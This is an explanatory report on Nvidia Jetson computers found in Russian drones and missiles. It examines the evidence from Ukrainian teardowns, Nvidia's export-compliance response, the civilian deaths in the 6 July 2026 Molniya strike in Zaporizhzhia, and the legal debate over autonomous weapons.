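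Colette Kress was interim chief executive for 11 days. Huang was chief executive again when he testified to Congress and when Zelensky appealed to Nvidia in early December to stop its chips from reaching Russian weapons.

### The board committee and the compliance programme

On the day Jones ruled out Huang's return, Nvidia announced a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs the three-director committee, which will meet at least quarterly and take advice from outside experts in law, national security and trade. Nvidia's existing national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee as well as to the chief executive.

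The committee oversees export compliance for the whole company, and Nvidia did not limit its work to particular products, so its remit appears to include the Jetson. But the announcement did not mention the Jetson or Russia, and Jones explained the decision by referring to advanced chips and the arrival of superintelligence, concerns far removed from the small computers used in drones. The directors could ask where the modules in Russian weapons came from, but the announcement does not commit them to doing so.

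By the end of the month, Nvidia had also told business partners to stop shipping servers to four countries in South-East Asia, the Financial Times reported, according to the Israeli site ynet (2026). Nvidia evidently has some power over what its partners do with its products, at least new ones. A similar order for Jetsons would be cruder, because it would also cut off every school and start-up in the countries it covered.

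On 30 November, the day before Huang's first appearance in Congress, Nvidia announced a wider compliance programme. Its most concrete measure applies to neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. Those outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by the US Commerce Department's export control bureau.

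Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, a small share even of Nvidia's data-centre business. Senator Warren said the company had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China alone (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Nvidia did not announce an equivalent of Fleet Intelligence for the Jetson.

Two other measures suit data centres much better than modules. Nvidia will continue to visit customers after delivery to check that its products are still where they should be. This works for a rack of servers in a known building, but a Jetson may be inside a robot that its owner has already sold. Nvidia will also apply new US rules on remote access. These cover customers who use chips in a foreign data centre over the internet, which a drone that carries its own computer does not need to do.

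The new management posts are more relevant. Nvidia is looking for an outside chief compliance officer to oversee export controls across its business and report to Huang and the board. A new vice president will lead a team that assesses the security risks of Nvidia's "products, services and customers", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. An obvious product for that team to assess would be the computer that Ukraine has linked to four families of Russian weapons.

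The Jetson appears to fall under the new oversight, but the specific checks are for data-centre products. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, also read the programme as a response to the alleged smuggling of AI processors. There is no sign that the Berlin protest prompted it. At the time, Nvidia was dealing with new US rules on Chinese access to its chips, a scandal over a customer under investigation for smuggling to China, and three days of testimony in Congress.

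### What Congress asked

Huang testified under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, in a closed session with leaders of two House committees. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, followed on 2 December, and Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Warren had asked in August for him to testify about reports that Nvidia technology was powering "Russia's war machine", but at the hearing she and the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, both devoted their opening remarks to China.

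According to Hendrix, the questions at the Senate hearing were about chip smuggling to China, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Russian weapons were not a main subject, though a senator could still have asked briefly about the Jetson during more than three hours of testimony. Less is known about the House session, because the public accounts come from members who attended. They described questions about China and Huang's dealings with Trump, and said they planned to release a transcript.

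The hearing did touch on another military use of Nvidia's products. CNBC had reported that the Chinese satellite company Chang Guang used 16 Nvidia A800 chips to train image-analysis software, and had linked the company's satellites to Iranian surveillance of US bases. Nvidia replied that it had not sold the A800 since 2023 and that its shipments to Chinese customers had complied with US export controls, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. Huang told the senators he would investigate. As with the Jetson, Nvidia defended the original sale, although the complaint was about what happened to the product afterwards.

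Huang came closest to addressing the wider problem in his opening statement. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that he admitted he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", and said the company now better understood the methods that "China and others" might use to obtain restricted technology. "Others" could include Russia, but he was speaking about restricted technology, and Nvidia defends the Jetson as an ordinary consumer product.

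After hearing Teter, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Nvidia probably had the controls of a company that makes video game chips. Mast was talking about chips that Congress already regards as strategic. Nvidia openly argues that consumer-style controls are appropriate for the Jetson, and neither the House nor the Senate appears to have examined that argument at any length.

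Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 2 December that the administration would investigate whether and how restricted chips had reached unauthorised recipients, and that Nvidia had agreed to cooperate, according to the Ukrainian service of Voice of America (2026). It is unclear whether "restricted chips" includes the Jetson. Democrats take control of Congress in January and will then be able to put the Russian drones on the agenda themselves. Gregory Meeks, their senior member on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, plans more public hearings.

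## Nvidia computers found in Russian drones and missiles

Ukrainian investigators say the Nvidia modules they have found in Russian weapons help drones navigate without satellite signals and recognise objects such as trucks or fuel tanks in camera images. There is good evidence that the modules were in the weapons. The evidence for what they did is strong for one drone, the Molniya, but thin for the S-71M cruise missile.

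### Finding the way and recognising targets

Most long-range drones and missiles navigate partly by satellite signals, such as those of the American GPS system. These signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to give the weapon a false position (spoofing). A weapon can also use motion sensors to track its position without any outside signal, but small errors add up over a long flight and take it off course.

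A camera can correct these errors. The crew loads pictures of the ground before launch, and in flight the drone's software matches them with the camera's view to find the drone's position. Jamming doesn't affect this method because it uses no radio signal, but fog, darkness or fresh snow can make the ground hard to match. Ukraine's attack drones also use this method, spotting landmarks on the way to their targets, as IEEE Spectrum reported in *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*.

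Recognising objects is a separate task. Developers train the software on thousands of pictures of broad classes such as "military truck" or "person", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. They do this in advance on larger computers, so the drone has to carry only the finished software, which a Jetson can run. The software learns only what things look like, not who is using them, so it could easily give an army truck and a delivery truck of the same model the same label.

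The next step depends on the weapon. The Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi, in *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), distinguishes "last-mile" guidance, in which an operator picks the target and the software only helps the drone home in on it, from autonomous targeting, in which the software also makes the final choice. The same module and camera can do either, so finding a Jetson in a wreck does not show whether a person chose the target.

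A drone could send its video to a computer on the ground and wait for instructions. But jamming can cut that link too, hills can block it when the drone flies low, and the transmission may give away the drone's position. Even a short delay matters in the last seconds of a dive. An onboard computer avoids these problems. Viktoria Kovalchuk, a spokeswoman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government organisation that develops military technology, said that a drone with such a module needs no connection to its operator once the operator has locked on to a target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) gives the same reason for both armies' interest in AI drones, along with a wish to depend less on human pilots.

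### Older Jetsons in earlier drones

Russian drones carried Nvidia computers well before the finds that led to the Berlin protest. In March 2023 Ukrainians showed the contents of a captured Lancet-3, a loitering munition that Russia had used successfully against Western-supplied armour and artillery. The drone contained a Jetson TX2, which is from an earlier generation than the Orin.

Faragasso reviewed pictures of this and other Lancets for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. In *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Faragasso concluded that the Jetson let the drone seek and track objects, and that Russian designers could program such a module to spot possible targets and pass them to an operator on the ground. The pictures came largely from Ukraine, and Faragasso did not handle the parts.

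Some of the early evidence came from the website of Albatross, a Russian company that makes the M5 reconnaissance drone. Faragasso cites the site for the company's use of a Jetson in an onboard image-analysis unit. Albatross also resold Jetsons and offered support for them on the site, according to UAS Vision's *NVIDIA Technology Found in Russian Military Drones*, which summarises an investigation by the group InformNapalm. The site shows, independently of Ukrainian forensics, that a Russian maker of military drones was using Jetsons. UAS Vision refers to Nvidia's "collaboration" with Albatross, but the site does not show that Nvidia had any dealings with the company.

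HUR has since found a Jetson TX2 and an Australian flight controller in another Russian loitering munition, the Klin, as Euromaidan Press reported in *Russia’s AI-enabled “Klin” drone runs on US-made Nvidia modules*.

These earlier finds support the critics on one point, that Nvidia could have read about its computers in Russian drones as early as March 2023, two years before the V2U became known.

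### The V2U loitering munition

HUR first noticed the V2U in September 2024, at a military school's public event in the Russian city of Kazan. Russia first used it in combat in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region, and HUR published a description of its parts on 9 June 2025. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert known by his call sign "Flash", had also inspected recovered V2Us. Both examiners are Ukrainian, and Beskrestnov works closely with the Ukrainian military.

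The drone has a wingspan of 1.2 metres and carries a warhead of about three kilograms. Most of its parts are Chinese, including the motor and the batteries. It can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. That fits Beskrestnov's lower range estimate of 40 to 60 kilometres better than his higher estimate of 80.

Accounts differ on which Leetop carrier board held the V2U's Jetson Orin. HUR called it an A203 in a statement quoted in Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025), while Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) calls it an A603. Both accounts identify the same Nvidia module.

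HUR inferred from the other parts that the V2U navigates by camera. The drone has a good camera, a 128-gigabyte drive that could hold pictures of the ground, and only one GPS receiver. The single receiver is weak evidence on its own, because a drone might have only one to save money. But Beskrestnov also reported a downward-pointing laser sensor that could measure the shape of the terrain. Together, these parts make HUR's inference reasonable.

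HUR also said the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The published parts are weaker evidence for this, because the drone has a mobile-phone router with a Ukrainian SIM card, which a pilot can use to fly it while watching its video. A V2U that hits a truck may therefore have had a person at the controls.

An attack in May 2025 shows how hard it is to tell whether pilots or software chose a V2U's targets. Beskrestnov reported that seven of the drones had struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. He said they formed a circle, using the colours painted on their wings to recognise one another, and then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. If the victims were civilians and the drones chose them, John Hardie wrote in the Long War Journal, the software might be unable to distinguish military from civilian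 targets, or its developers might have set it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because soldiers often use them. Pilots may also have chosen some of the targets over the mobile link, which would make the attack poor evidence about the software.

Two days after HUR's statement, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) repeated the findings and attributed them to HUR. The institute, an American research group, follows the war carefully but had not tested the claim itself. About a year later, TechRadar discussed HUR's classification of the V2U as an AI weapon and noted that there was still no independent confirmation.

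Stepanenko, who works at the same institute, published her report a week before HUR's statement. As its title suggests, she was sceptical about how far either side had got with AI drones. That was a fair judgement in June 2025, but the Molniya is now a good reason to revise it.

### The Shahed MS001

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran-2. The ordinary version flies to fixed coordinates. In June 2025 Ukraine recovered a new version, the MS001, with a camera and an Nvidia Jetson computer.

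Beskrestnov was again among the first to publish evidence. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, printed his photographs, dated 19 June, of a Jetson Orin from a Shahed that had come down in Ukraine. The drone also had an eight-element Iranian antenna designed to keep receiving GPS despite jamming. HUR added the Jetson Orin to War & Sanctions, its public database of foreign parts, on 27 June.

The database entry, *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), identifies the part as a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit, which Nvidia sells with a carrier board for learning and prototyping. Tom's Hardware later wrote that HUR had reported a more powerful model, the Orin NX, in the MS001. The entry is the better source. Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov also gave the speed of the drone's module as 67 trillion operations per second, which fits the entry and is less than half of what the Orin NX can reach.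 A developer kit is an odd choice for a weapon meant for mass production. Russian engineers may still have been experimenting, or they may have used whatever they could buy.

HUR believed that the new module could recognise targets and steer the drone in its final approach, according to United24 Media's report on the upgraded Shahed. Klochkov made much stronger claims in a LinkedIn post. He said the MS001 "doesn't carry coordinates, it thinks", and called it a "digital predator" that picks the most valuable target and adapts when the target moves. He also described thermal imaging and equipment for coordinating with other drones. Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying that the MS001 "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands".

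The list of parts is useful, but Klochkov published nothing that would let an outsider check the drone's behaviour. His account is also less certain because HUR found a device in the MS001 that converts the camera's signal into high-definition digital video. United24 Media took this as a sign that the drone might send live pictures to an operator, who could then help choose the target. The converter could also just have prepared the video for the Jetson. Militarnyi's November article also leaves the question open, saying the module allowed either guidance in the final approach or automatic target selection.

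The description of the MS001 as a "digital predator" comes from one general, and nobody outside Ukraine appears to have examined one of the drones and published the results. Photographs from two Ukrainian sources make it very likely that the drone contains a Jetson, which could plausibly guide it in the final approach.

### The S-71M Monochrome missile

The S-71M is a stealthy cruise missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres, which Russia launches from fighters or large drones. HUR, which uses the name Defence Intelligence of Ukraine in English, announced on 12 August 2026 that it had found a Jetson Orin in one. HUR said in *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) that this "may indicate" the use of AI.

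The markings on the missile's computer are more informative than those on the drones' computers. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, Anton Shilov read them from HUR's photograph and concluded that the module resembled an Orin NX, which can perform up to 157 trillion operations per second. According to Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile*, HUR's database gives March 2025 as the date of manufacture. Shilov got the same date from the chip, but described it as the month when a factory packaged it.

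The module therefore cannot be left over from before 2022, when Nvidia closed its Russian offices. The model alone also rules this out, because Nvidia did not release the Orin NX until 2023, as OODA Loop pointed out in *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. But the date does not show whether Russia bought the module new or used. HUR did not say when it recovered the missile, and up to 17 months passed between when the chip was packaged and the announcement, long enough for a start-up to buy a module, use it and sell it.

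Shilov suggested that the module might analyse pictures from a camera and pass the results to a separate computer that steers the missile. This is a sensible guess, but it is based partly on Shilov's mistaken claim that the missile contained a Chinese camera, the Honpho TS130C-01. HUR had listed that camera in the same announcement as a part from the Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone. The announcement covered 35 components from several weapons, including a radar seeker for the Geran-2 and parts of the Kinzhal missile, so the components are easy to mix up.

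Without the camera, HUR's announcement covers only the module, not what it was connected to. A missile could use a Jetson to compare the ground with stored pictures, recognise a target, or do some other computing. HUR's wording, "may indicate", is about as strong as the published evidence supports.

No one has independently confirmed this find either, as the Czech portal Centrum.cz noted in *Ukrajinská rozvědka*. When asked about the missile, Nvidia did not dispute that the module was its own, but it did not confirm this in the way it later did for the drones. HUR also has an interest in such finds and used this one to call for stronger sanctions. Still, it could easily have claimed more about the module's role if it had wanted to exaggerate.

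### The Molniya

Ukrainian specialists say that Russia tested an AI-guided version of the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone, around the city of Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026. The attack that killed three civilians on 6 July took place during these tests.

In an early report, TechRadar quoted a description of a Molniya with "only a camera and a computer", but could only speculate that the computer was a Jetson. Ukrainian air defence commanders suspected autonomous guidance because the recovered drones had Nvidia modules but no communication antennas, according to International Business Times. The missing antennas are a stronger clue than the modules, since a pilot cannot fly a drone without a radio link or cable. The V2U, by contrast, had both a Jetson and a way for a pilot to take over.

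In August, Nvidia looked at photographs of the modules and confirmed to the New York Times that they were Jetson Orins. This is the only one of the four finds that a party outside Ukraine has confirmed, and Nvidia had no obvious reason to do so if the modules weren't its own. The news reports do not specify the Orin model.

Accounts differ on where the modules came from. Tom's Hardware reported that investigators recovered them from the 6 July attack and from intact test drones. International Business Times also mentioned debris from that attack and from others in the region. The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, reported that they were found in the wreckage of other drones. All three were summarising the New York Times, so the difference probably comes from paraphrasing. It matters little to whether this type of Molniya used a Jetson, but more to what killed the three people.

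Investigators had the software from the Molniya's modules, although they have not published it. The files they read were terrain pictures, which correspond to navigation, and a list of the kinds of object to attack, which corresponds to recognition. For the other weapons, outsiders have to infer the module's purpose from the parts around it.

### Reports from November 2026

Militarnyi's article of 24 November covers the same four cases from 2025 and August 2026 and adds detail about the Molniya. There was no major new find in November.

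Centrum.cz reported a claim by Gamers Nexus, an American channel that reviews computer hardware, that Jetsons are common in Russia's Zala Z20 reconnaissance drones and occasionally found in the older Z16. If this is true, Russia also uses Jetsons in drones that find targets for other weapons and may fly many missions. The claim is plausible because the same Russian company makes the Lancet, but Centrum.cz gives no numbers and does not explain how Gamers Nexus knows, so it needs better support.

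The published results of the month's best-documented teardown list no Nvidia part. The Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* describes a Ukrainian intelligence report on a Geran-4 shot down near Kyiv in August. The drone had nearly 100 non-Russian components, including chips from CTS, Vishay and STMicroelectronics. A modern Russian attack drone can apparently contain a lot of Western electronics without a Jetson.

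### What a teardown can show

Investigators usually start with the markings on a part, which can identify the maker, the model and sometimes the date of manufacture. Only 12 of the Geran-4's foreign parts had markings that showed when they were made: seven in 2026, three in 2025 and two in 2024. The date of manufacture is the earliest a part could have been sold, but the sale may have come much later. Markings can also be false, so Nvidia's confirmation of the Molniya modules was useful.

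HUR publishes the finds in a database, but its entries can be very short. The entry for the MS001 has a photograph, the module's name and maker, the country where the maker is headquartered and the date of publication. It has no serial number, date of manufacture or information about where the drone came down, so an outsider cannot use it to check the find. HUR may well know more than it publishes, and Ukrainian officials say they send serial numbers to manufacturers privately. HUR also asks readers to send in anything they know about a part's origin or how it reached Russia.

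Stored files are better evidence of a module's purpose than anything on its exterior. Investigators can read them only if the module survived the crash and is not encrypted. The files show what the builders wanted the weapon to do, but not how often it succeeds. Investigators would also need to know how many drones flew, what each was meant to hit and what it actually hit. Russia may have such records. Ukraine mainly sees the drones that reach its territory, and it learns most from those that fail to explode.

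A teardown alone cannot identify the seller because intermediaries leave no mark on the circuit board, but investigators can start a search from a serial number. Vlasiuk told the Kyiv Independent that parts pass through three or four intermediaries on the way to Russia.

### How many Russian weapons have one

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the share of Russian drones that carry a Jetson. Ukraine's prosecutors say that investigators have identified more than 16,000 foreign components in Russian weapons since 2022, and HUR has published about 6,300 of them. These totals can't be used to estimate the share because they don't include how many weapons of each type investigators examined or how many of those contained an Nvidia module. The examined weapons are also not a random sample, since investigators have more reason to take apart a new kind of drone than another copy of one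 they already know.

The closest thing to a count of these modules is Beskrestnov's estimate from mid-May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day. If every one had a Jetson, Russia would have needed 900 to 1,500 modules a month for this drone alone. That is far more than a few stray purchases would supply, but a small share of Nvidia's sales. Even the upper figure comes to about 18,000 a year, while Shilov guesses that Nvidia sells hundreds of thousands of Orin NX modules a year, perhaps millions.

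This is one expert's estimate for one drone over a short period, and Russia may since have built more or fewer V2Us. The uncertainty is greater for the Shahed. Russia launches hundreds of attack drones on some nights, and most could be ordinary ones that fly to fixed coordinates. HUR could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many Shaheds it has examined since June 2025 and how many of them had a Jetson.

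## The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026

The Molniya attracted more attention than the other Russian weapons with Nvidia computers because one of these drones killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators had sent it towards a petrol station. According to Ukrainian officials, its onboard software picked the exact point to hit, but the drone crashed into a building first. There is good evidence that Molniyas of this type could pick their own aim points, but it is much less clear whether the software's choice contributed to the deaths.

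### The attack

Most public information about the attack comes from Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), published in The New York Times on 24 August. The Molniya, a small drone that looks like a model aeroplane, failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the station. It struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student who had tried to run. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, later died of their wounds, according to Censor.NET's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, a Ukrainian report on the investigation.

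The drone was flying in a group of about six. The region's military governor, the commander of the city's air defences and an air defence team on duty that day all said this, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”*, a Romanian version of the investigation. Zaporizhzhia is 14 kilometres from the front line. Local air defence officials said Russia aimed its autonomous drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. It is unclear why Russia chose these targets for the tests.

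Russian pilots had attacked petrol stations in the city before. In April 2025 an FPV drone, which a pilot normally steers using video from its camera, hit the gas equipment at one station and started a fire, according to Militarnyi's *Enemy FPV Drone Attacks Civilian Facility in Zaporizhzhia* (2025). The fact that the target was a petrol station is therefore not evidence that software chose it.

According to the Ukrainian account, operators picked the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there, and its software took over close to the station. The software then searched for a kind of object it had been trained to recognise, most likely a propane tank.

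Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that machines were now deciding to strike, and compared the future to a "Terminator" film. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". The two descriptions are compatible. People had decided in advance which kinds of object to attack and had narrowed the choice to a few objects at one address, and the software then made the final choice.

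### Which drones the evidence came from

The Ukrainian forensic team examined wreckage from the fatal attack and other attacks in the city. Some of the test drones had failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Officials showed two of these to reporters from The New York Times, who photographed the Nvidia module inside each and sent the pictures to the company.

Nvidia's confirmation that the pictures showed Jetson Orins therefore applies to those two drones. The independent Russian outlet Meduza pointed out in *NYT* (2026) that the investigation does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

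Public information about the fatal drone comes only from what Ukrainian officials and experts told Kramer. They said that debris from the attack contained Nvidia computers and that they could read the chip because it was unencrypted. But about six drones were flying together, so a module from the attack may not have come from the one that hit the building. That drone exploded, which could easily have made its circuit board unreadable. The team may still have recovered the board, but the published accounts don't establish whether it did.

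The lack of a readable module from the fatal drone would matter little if all six drones were the same. Officials said the group shared several features with Russia's other AI tests, including a launch in waves. Conclusions about the fatal drone depend partly on its resemblance to drones that investigators could take apart. This is reasonable evidence, though weaker than a readable module from the drone itself.

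### No antennas and no radio traffic

Air defence commanders first suspected autonomous targeting because antennas were missing from the drones. This evidence is strongest for drones that did not explode, since a blast can tear an antenna off. According to Meduza, Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna. Officials also said that none of the drones in the group that carried out the fatal attack was transmitting.

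A pilot can also control a drone through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. Ukrainian crews can follow an ordinary drone by tuning a receiver to its frequency, but this does not work with fibre optics, an engineer in a Ukrainian drone workshop explained in a Pulitzer Center report. A fibre-optic drone would match both the missing antennas and the radio silence. However, it has to carry a spool of cable. Investigators would probably have noticed a spool in an intact drone, and none of the accounts mentions one.

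The pilots may instead have controlled the drone over the mobile phone network. In Ukrinform's *Russian forces using hard-to-jam LTE-controlled drones in attacks on Zaporizhzhia*, the Ukrainian military spokesperson Voloshyn said Russian troops were probably doing this in attacks on the city. Ukraine could jam such drones only by cutting off civilians' phones as well. Voloshyn considered fibre-optic control less likely because of the distance.

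An air defence crew that listens for the usual drone frequencies might miss a drone's modem among the signals from a city's phones. But a modem also needs an antenna, though it can be small. Ukrainian investigators had already found a mobile router in the V2U, so they knew to look for this equipment.

The drone may also have had no pilot and no ability to choose a target, and could have followed a stored route to fixed coordinates, much as aircraft autopilots have done for decades. The New York Times acknowledged that a missing antenna does not rule this out, but argued that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip.

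That argument is incomplete because navigating by camera takes a capable computer, even on a flight to a fixed point, and the module contained terrain pictures for that purpose. For example, the navigation system that IEEE Spectrum describes runs on a neural network, a type of software that learns from examples. A drone that navigates by camera and never chooses a target could therefore carry this module and lack the antennas.

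The developers of a drone that sends nothing back could still learn how it performed in a test. Russian forces often fly reconnaissance drones that can film the strikes, Antena 3 reported, and spies in the city may also report the damage.

### The files from the modules

Investigators say the module's code contained a list of objects to attack, such as propane tanks. This is the best evidence for autonomous targeting, because a drone that only flies to fixed coordinates would not need such a list.

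Software for "last-mile" guidance might include a similar list, and some of Russia's tests with the V2U were limited to such guidance. But it requires a pilot to see the drone's video and mark the target first, and the Molniyas apparently had no link for this. The missing antennas and the list of objects are therefore much stronger evidence together than separately.

Ukraine has not published the files, so outsiders cannot check whether the code would have steered the drone into an object or only labelled it on the video. Nvidia identified the hardware from photographs and did not confirm anything about the software.

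Even a complete copy of the code would show only what the developers had prepared the drone to do. To learn what happened on 6 July, investigators would need a record of the camera's footage and how the software classified it, which none of the accounts mentions. Kramer wrote that the target was "most likely" propane tanks, which suggests that the experts inferred it from the list and the drone's destination.

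According to Tom's Hardware, Zaporizhzhia's defences include about 390 kilometres of anti-drone netting, as well as plastic sheets propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheets would be little use against a drone that flies to fixed coordinates, so whoever put them up evidently expects drones that can recognise the tanks.

### Whether the software's choice caused the deaths

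Reports of the attack often treat three separate claims as one: that the drone carried an Nvidia module, that it chose its own aim point, and that this choice killed three people. Operators had selected a gas station as the target, and the drone never reached it. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, wrongly says the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station".

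The first claim is very likely true. Ukrainian investigators found Jetsons in debris from the attack, and Nvidia confirmed the same product in two similar drones. The second is plausible, but the drone may have crashed before its software had chosen anything. The third claim depends on when and why the drone went off course.

Ukraine has published no flight data showing whether the software had already recognised a tank and was steering towards it. If it was, the building may have been in the way, and the choice of aim point would have helped to cause the crash. The drone may instead still have been following landmarks to the station when it flew too low. In that case, a drone with fixed coordinates and no recognition software would have hit the same wall and killed the same people if it had made the same error in height.

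The software was apparently searching for tanks, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it targeted Bubynets, Svirin or Karpii. The lack of a pilot may still have mattered, because someone watching the video might have seen the building and flown the drone over it. This is only a possibility, since pilots crash drones into buildings too, and it is a separate complaint from the one about machines choosing whom to kill.

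The drone missed, but the people who sent it are still responsible for the danger to civilians. If it had worked as intended, it would have exploded at a propane tank in a city.

Whether the software had selected a tank matters less to the complaint against Nvidia. If the fatal drone had the same module and files as the intact ones, a Jetson was helping it navigate when it hit the building, so Nvidia's product was involved in the deaths even if the targeting software had not yet done anything.

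### Bondar's judgement and the Russian response

Kateryna Bondar studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. She told Kramer that this would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with a self-targeting system had caused civilian deaths. Her claim covers only documented cases of Russian drones killing civilians. It could be true even if a navigation error caused the crash, because it requires only that the drone had such a system.

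Some retellings left out these qualifications. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". This omits "civilian" and implies that nobody was involved in the targeting, although operators had chosen the petrol station. Russia's ordinary Shaheds, which fly to stored coordinates, had also been killing people for years without a pilot.

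There may have been earlier cases that nobody could document, such as the V2U attack on Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. The Molniya case is better documented because investigators had intact drones and readable files.

Bondar also called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module shows that the drone had enough computing power, but Russia also uses Jetsons in drones flown by human pilots. The list of objects would be better proof if Ukraine published it.

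Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, so there is no Russian account of how the drone worked to compare with the Ukrainian one. The remaining doubts come from gaps in the published evidence, and Ukraine could resolve some of them by letting outside specialists examine the modules.

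### Ukraine's own autonomous strikes

Ukraine has also used drones that choose their own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a battlefield test from two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. The main evidence for this single test is the account of a company that makes such drones. If it is accurate, autonomous drones had killed people about two years before the Zaporizhzhia attack.

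The instructions for that test were much broader than those for the Molniya, which was supposed to look for certain objects at one petrol station. Most people near the front are soldiers, so the drone's operators may have relied on the location to protect civilians. This works only if no civilian, medic or surrendering soldier is in the area.

In July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukrainian defence minister, described newer tests of a drone that chose its targets with no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had used it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but had not yet mass-produced it (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He said the drones attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians.

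Nobody appears to have verified this independently. Fedorov is an enthusiastic advocate of robotic warfare who argues that robots and drones should do the fighting wherever possible to save soldiers' lives. He also said he might work for a company developing this weapon if he moved to the private sector.

The Crimean tests resemble the Russian ones in that fuel stores and propane tanks are both containers that software can learn to recognise by their shape. The shape does not show whether an army or a taxi driver uses the fuel. Whether an attack on a tank is lawful depends on what the tank is for and who is nearby, which the operators have to find out before they launch.

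### What the law of war requires

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to them. Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions, such as checking the target. The people who plan and order the attack have these duties and can't hand them over to the drone.

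A petrol station is normally a civilian object, though it can become a military objective if it supplies an army. Local officials described the one in Zaporizhzhia as civilian, and no account reports a military use. If the officials are right, attacking it was unlawful with any weapon. A drone that has learned to attack propane tanks can endanger civilians even when its software works as its developers intended.

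Rights groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) object that autonomous weapons effectively leave machines to interpret the law. Other experts quoted by Kramer think armies should eventually be required to put AI in their weapons, because a drone with a camera can make some decision before it strikes, whereas a shell falls without any check of what it will hit. Their argument is stronger for software that can call off an attack when it detects people than for software that only detects tanks. Nothing in the published description of the Molniya's files suggests that the drone could call off an attack.

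The ICRC says in an advocacy paper that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but leaves some questions unanswered. It proposes prohibiting those that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restricting the rest. A Molniya that looks for propane tanks would probably fall under the restrictions, unless its behaviour proved too unpredictable. The quadcopters near Bakhmut, which apparently attacked people directly, would be a clearer candidate for prohibition.

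### The UN talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block a new agreement.

In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) judged that a draft by a group of government experts captured many areas of agreement, but said a binding treaty would need several more elements. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations. A review conference of the convention met in Geneva for five days in November, during which the ICRC again urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

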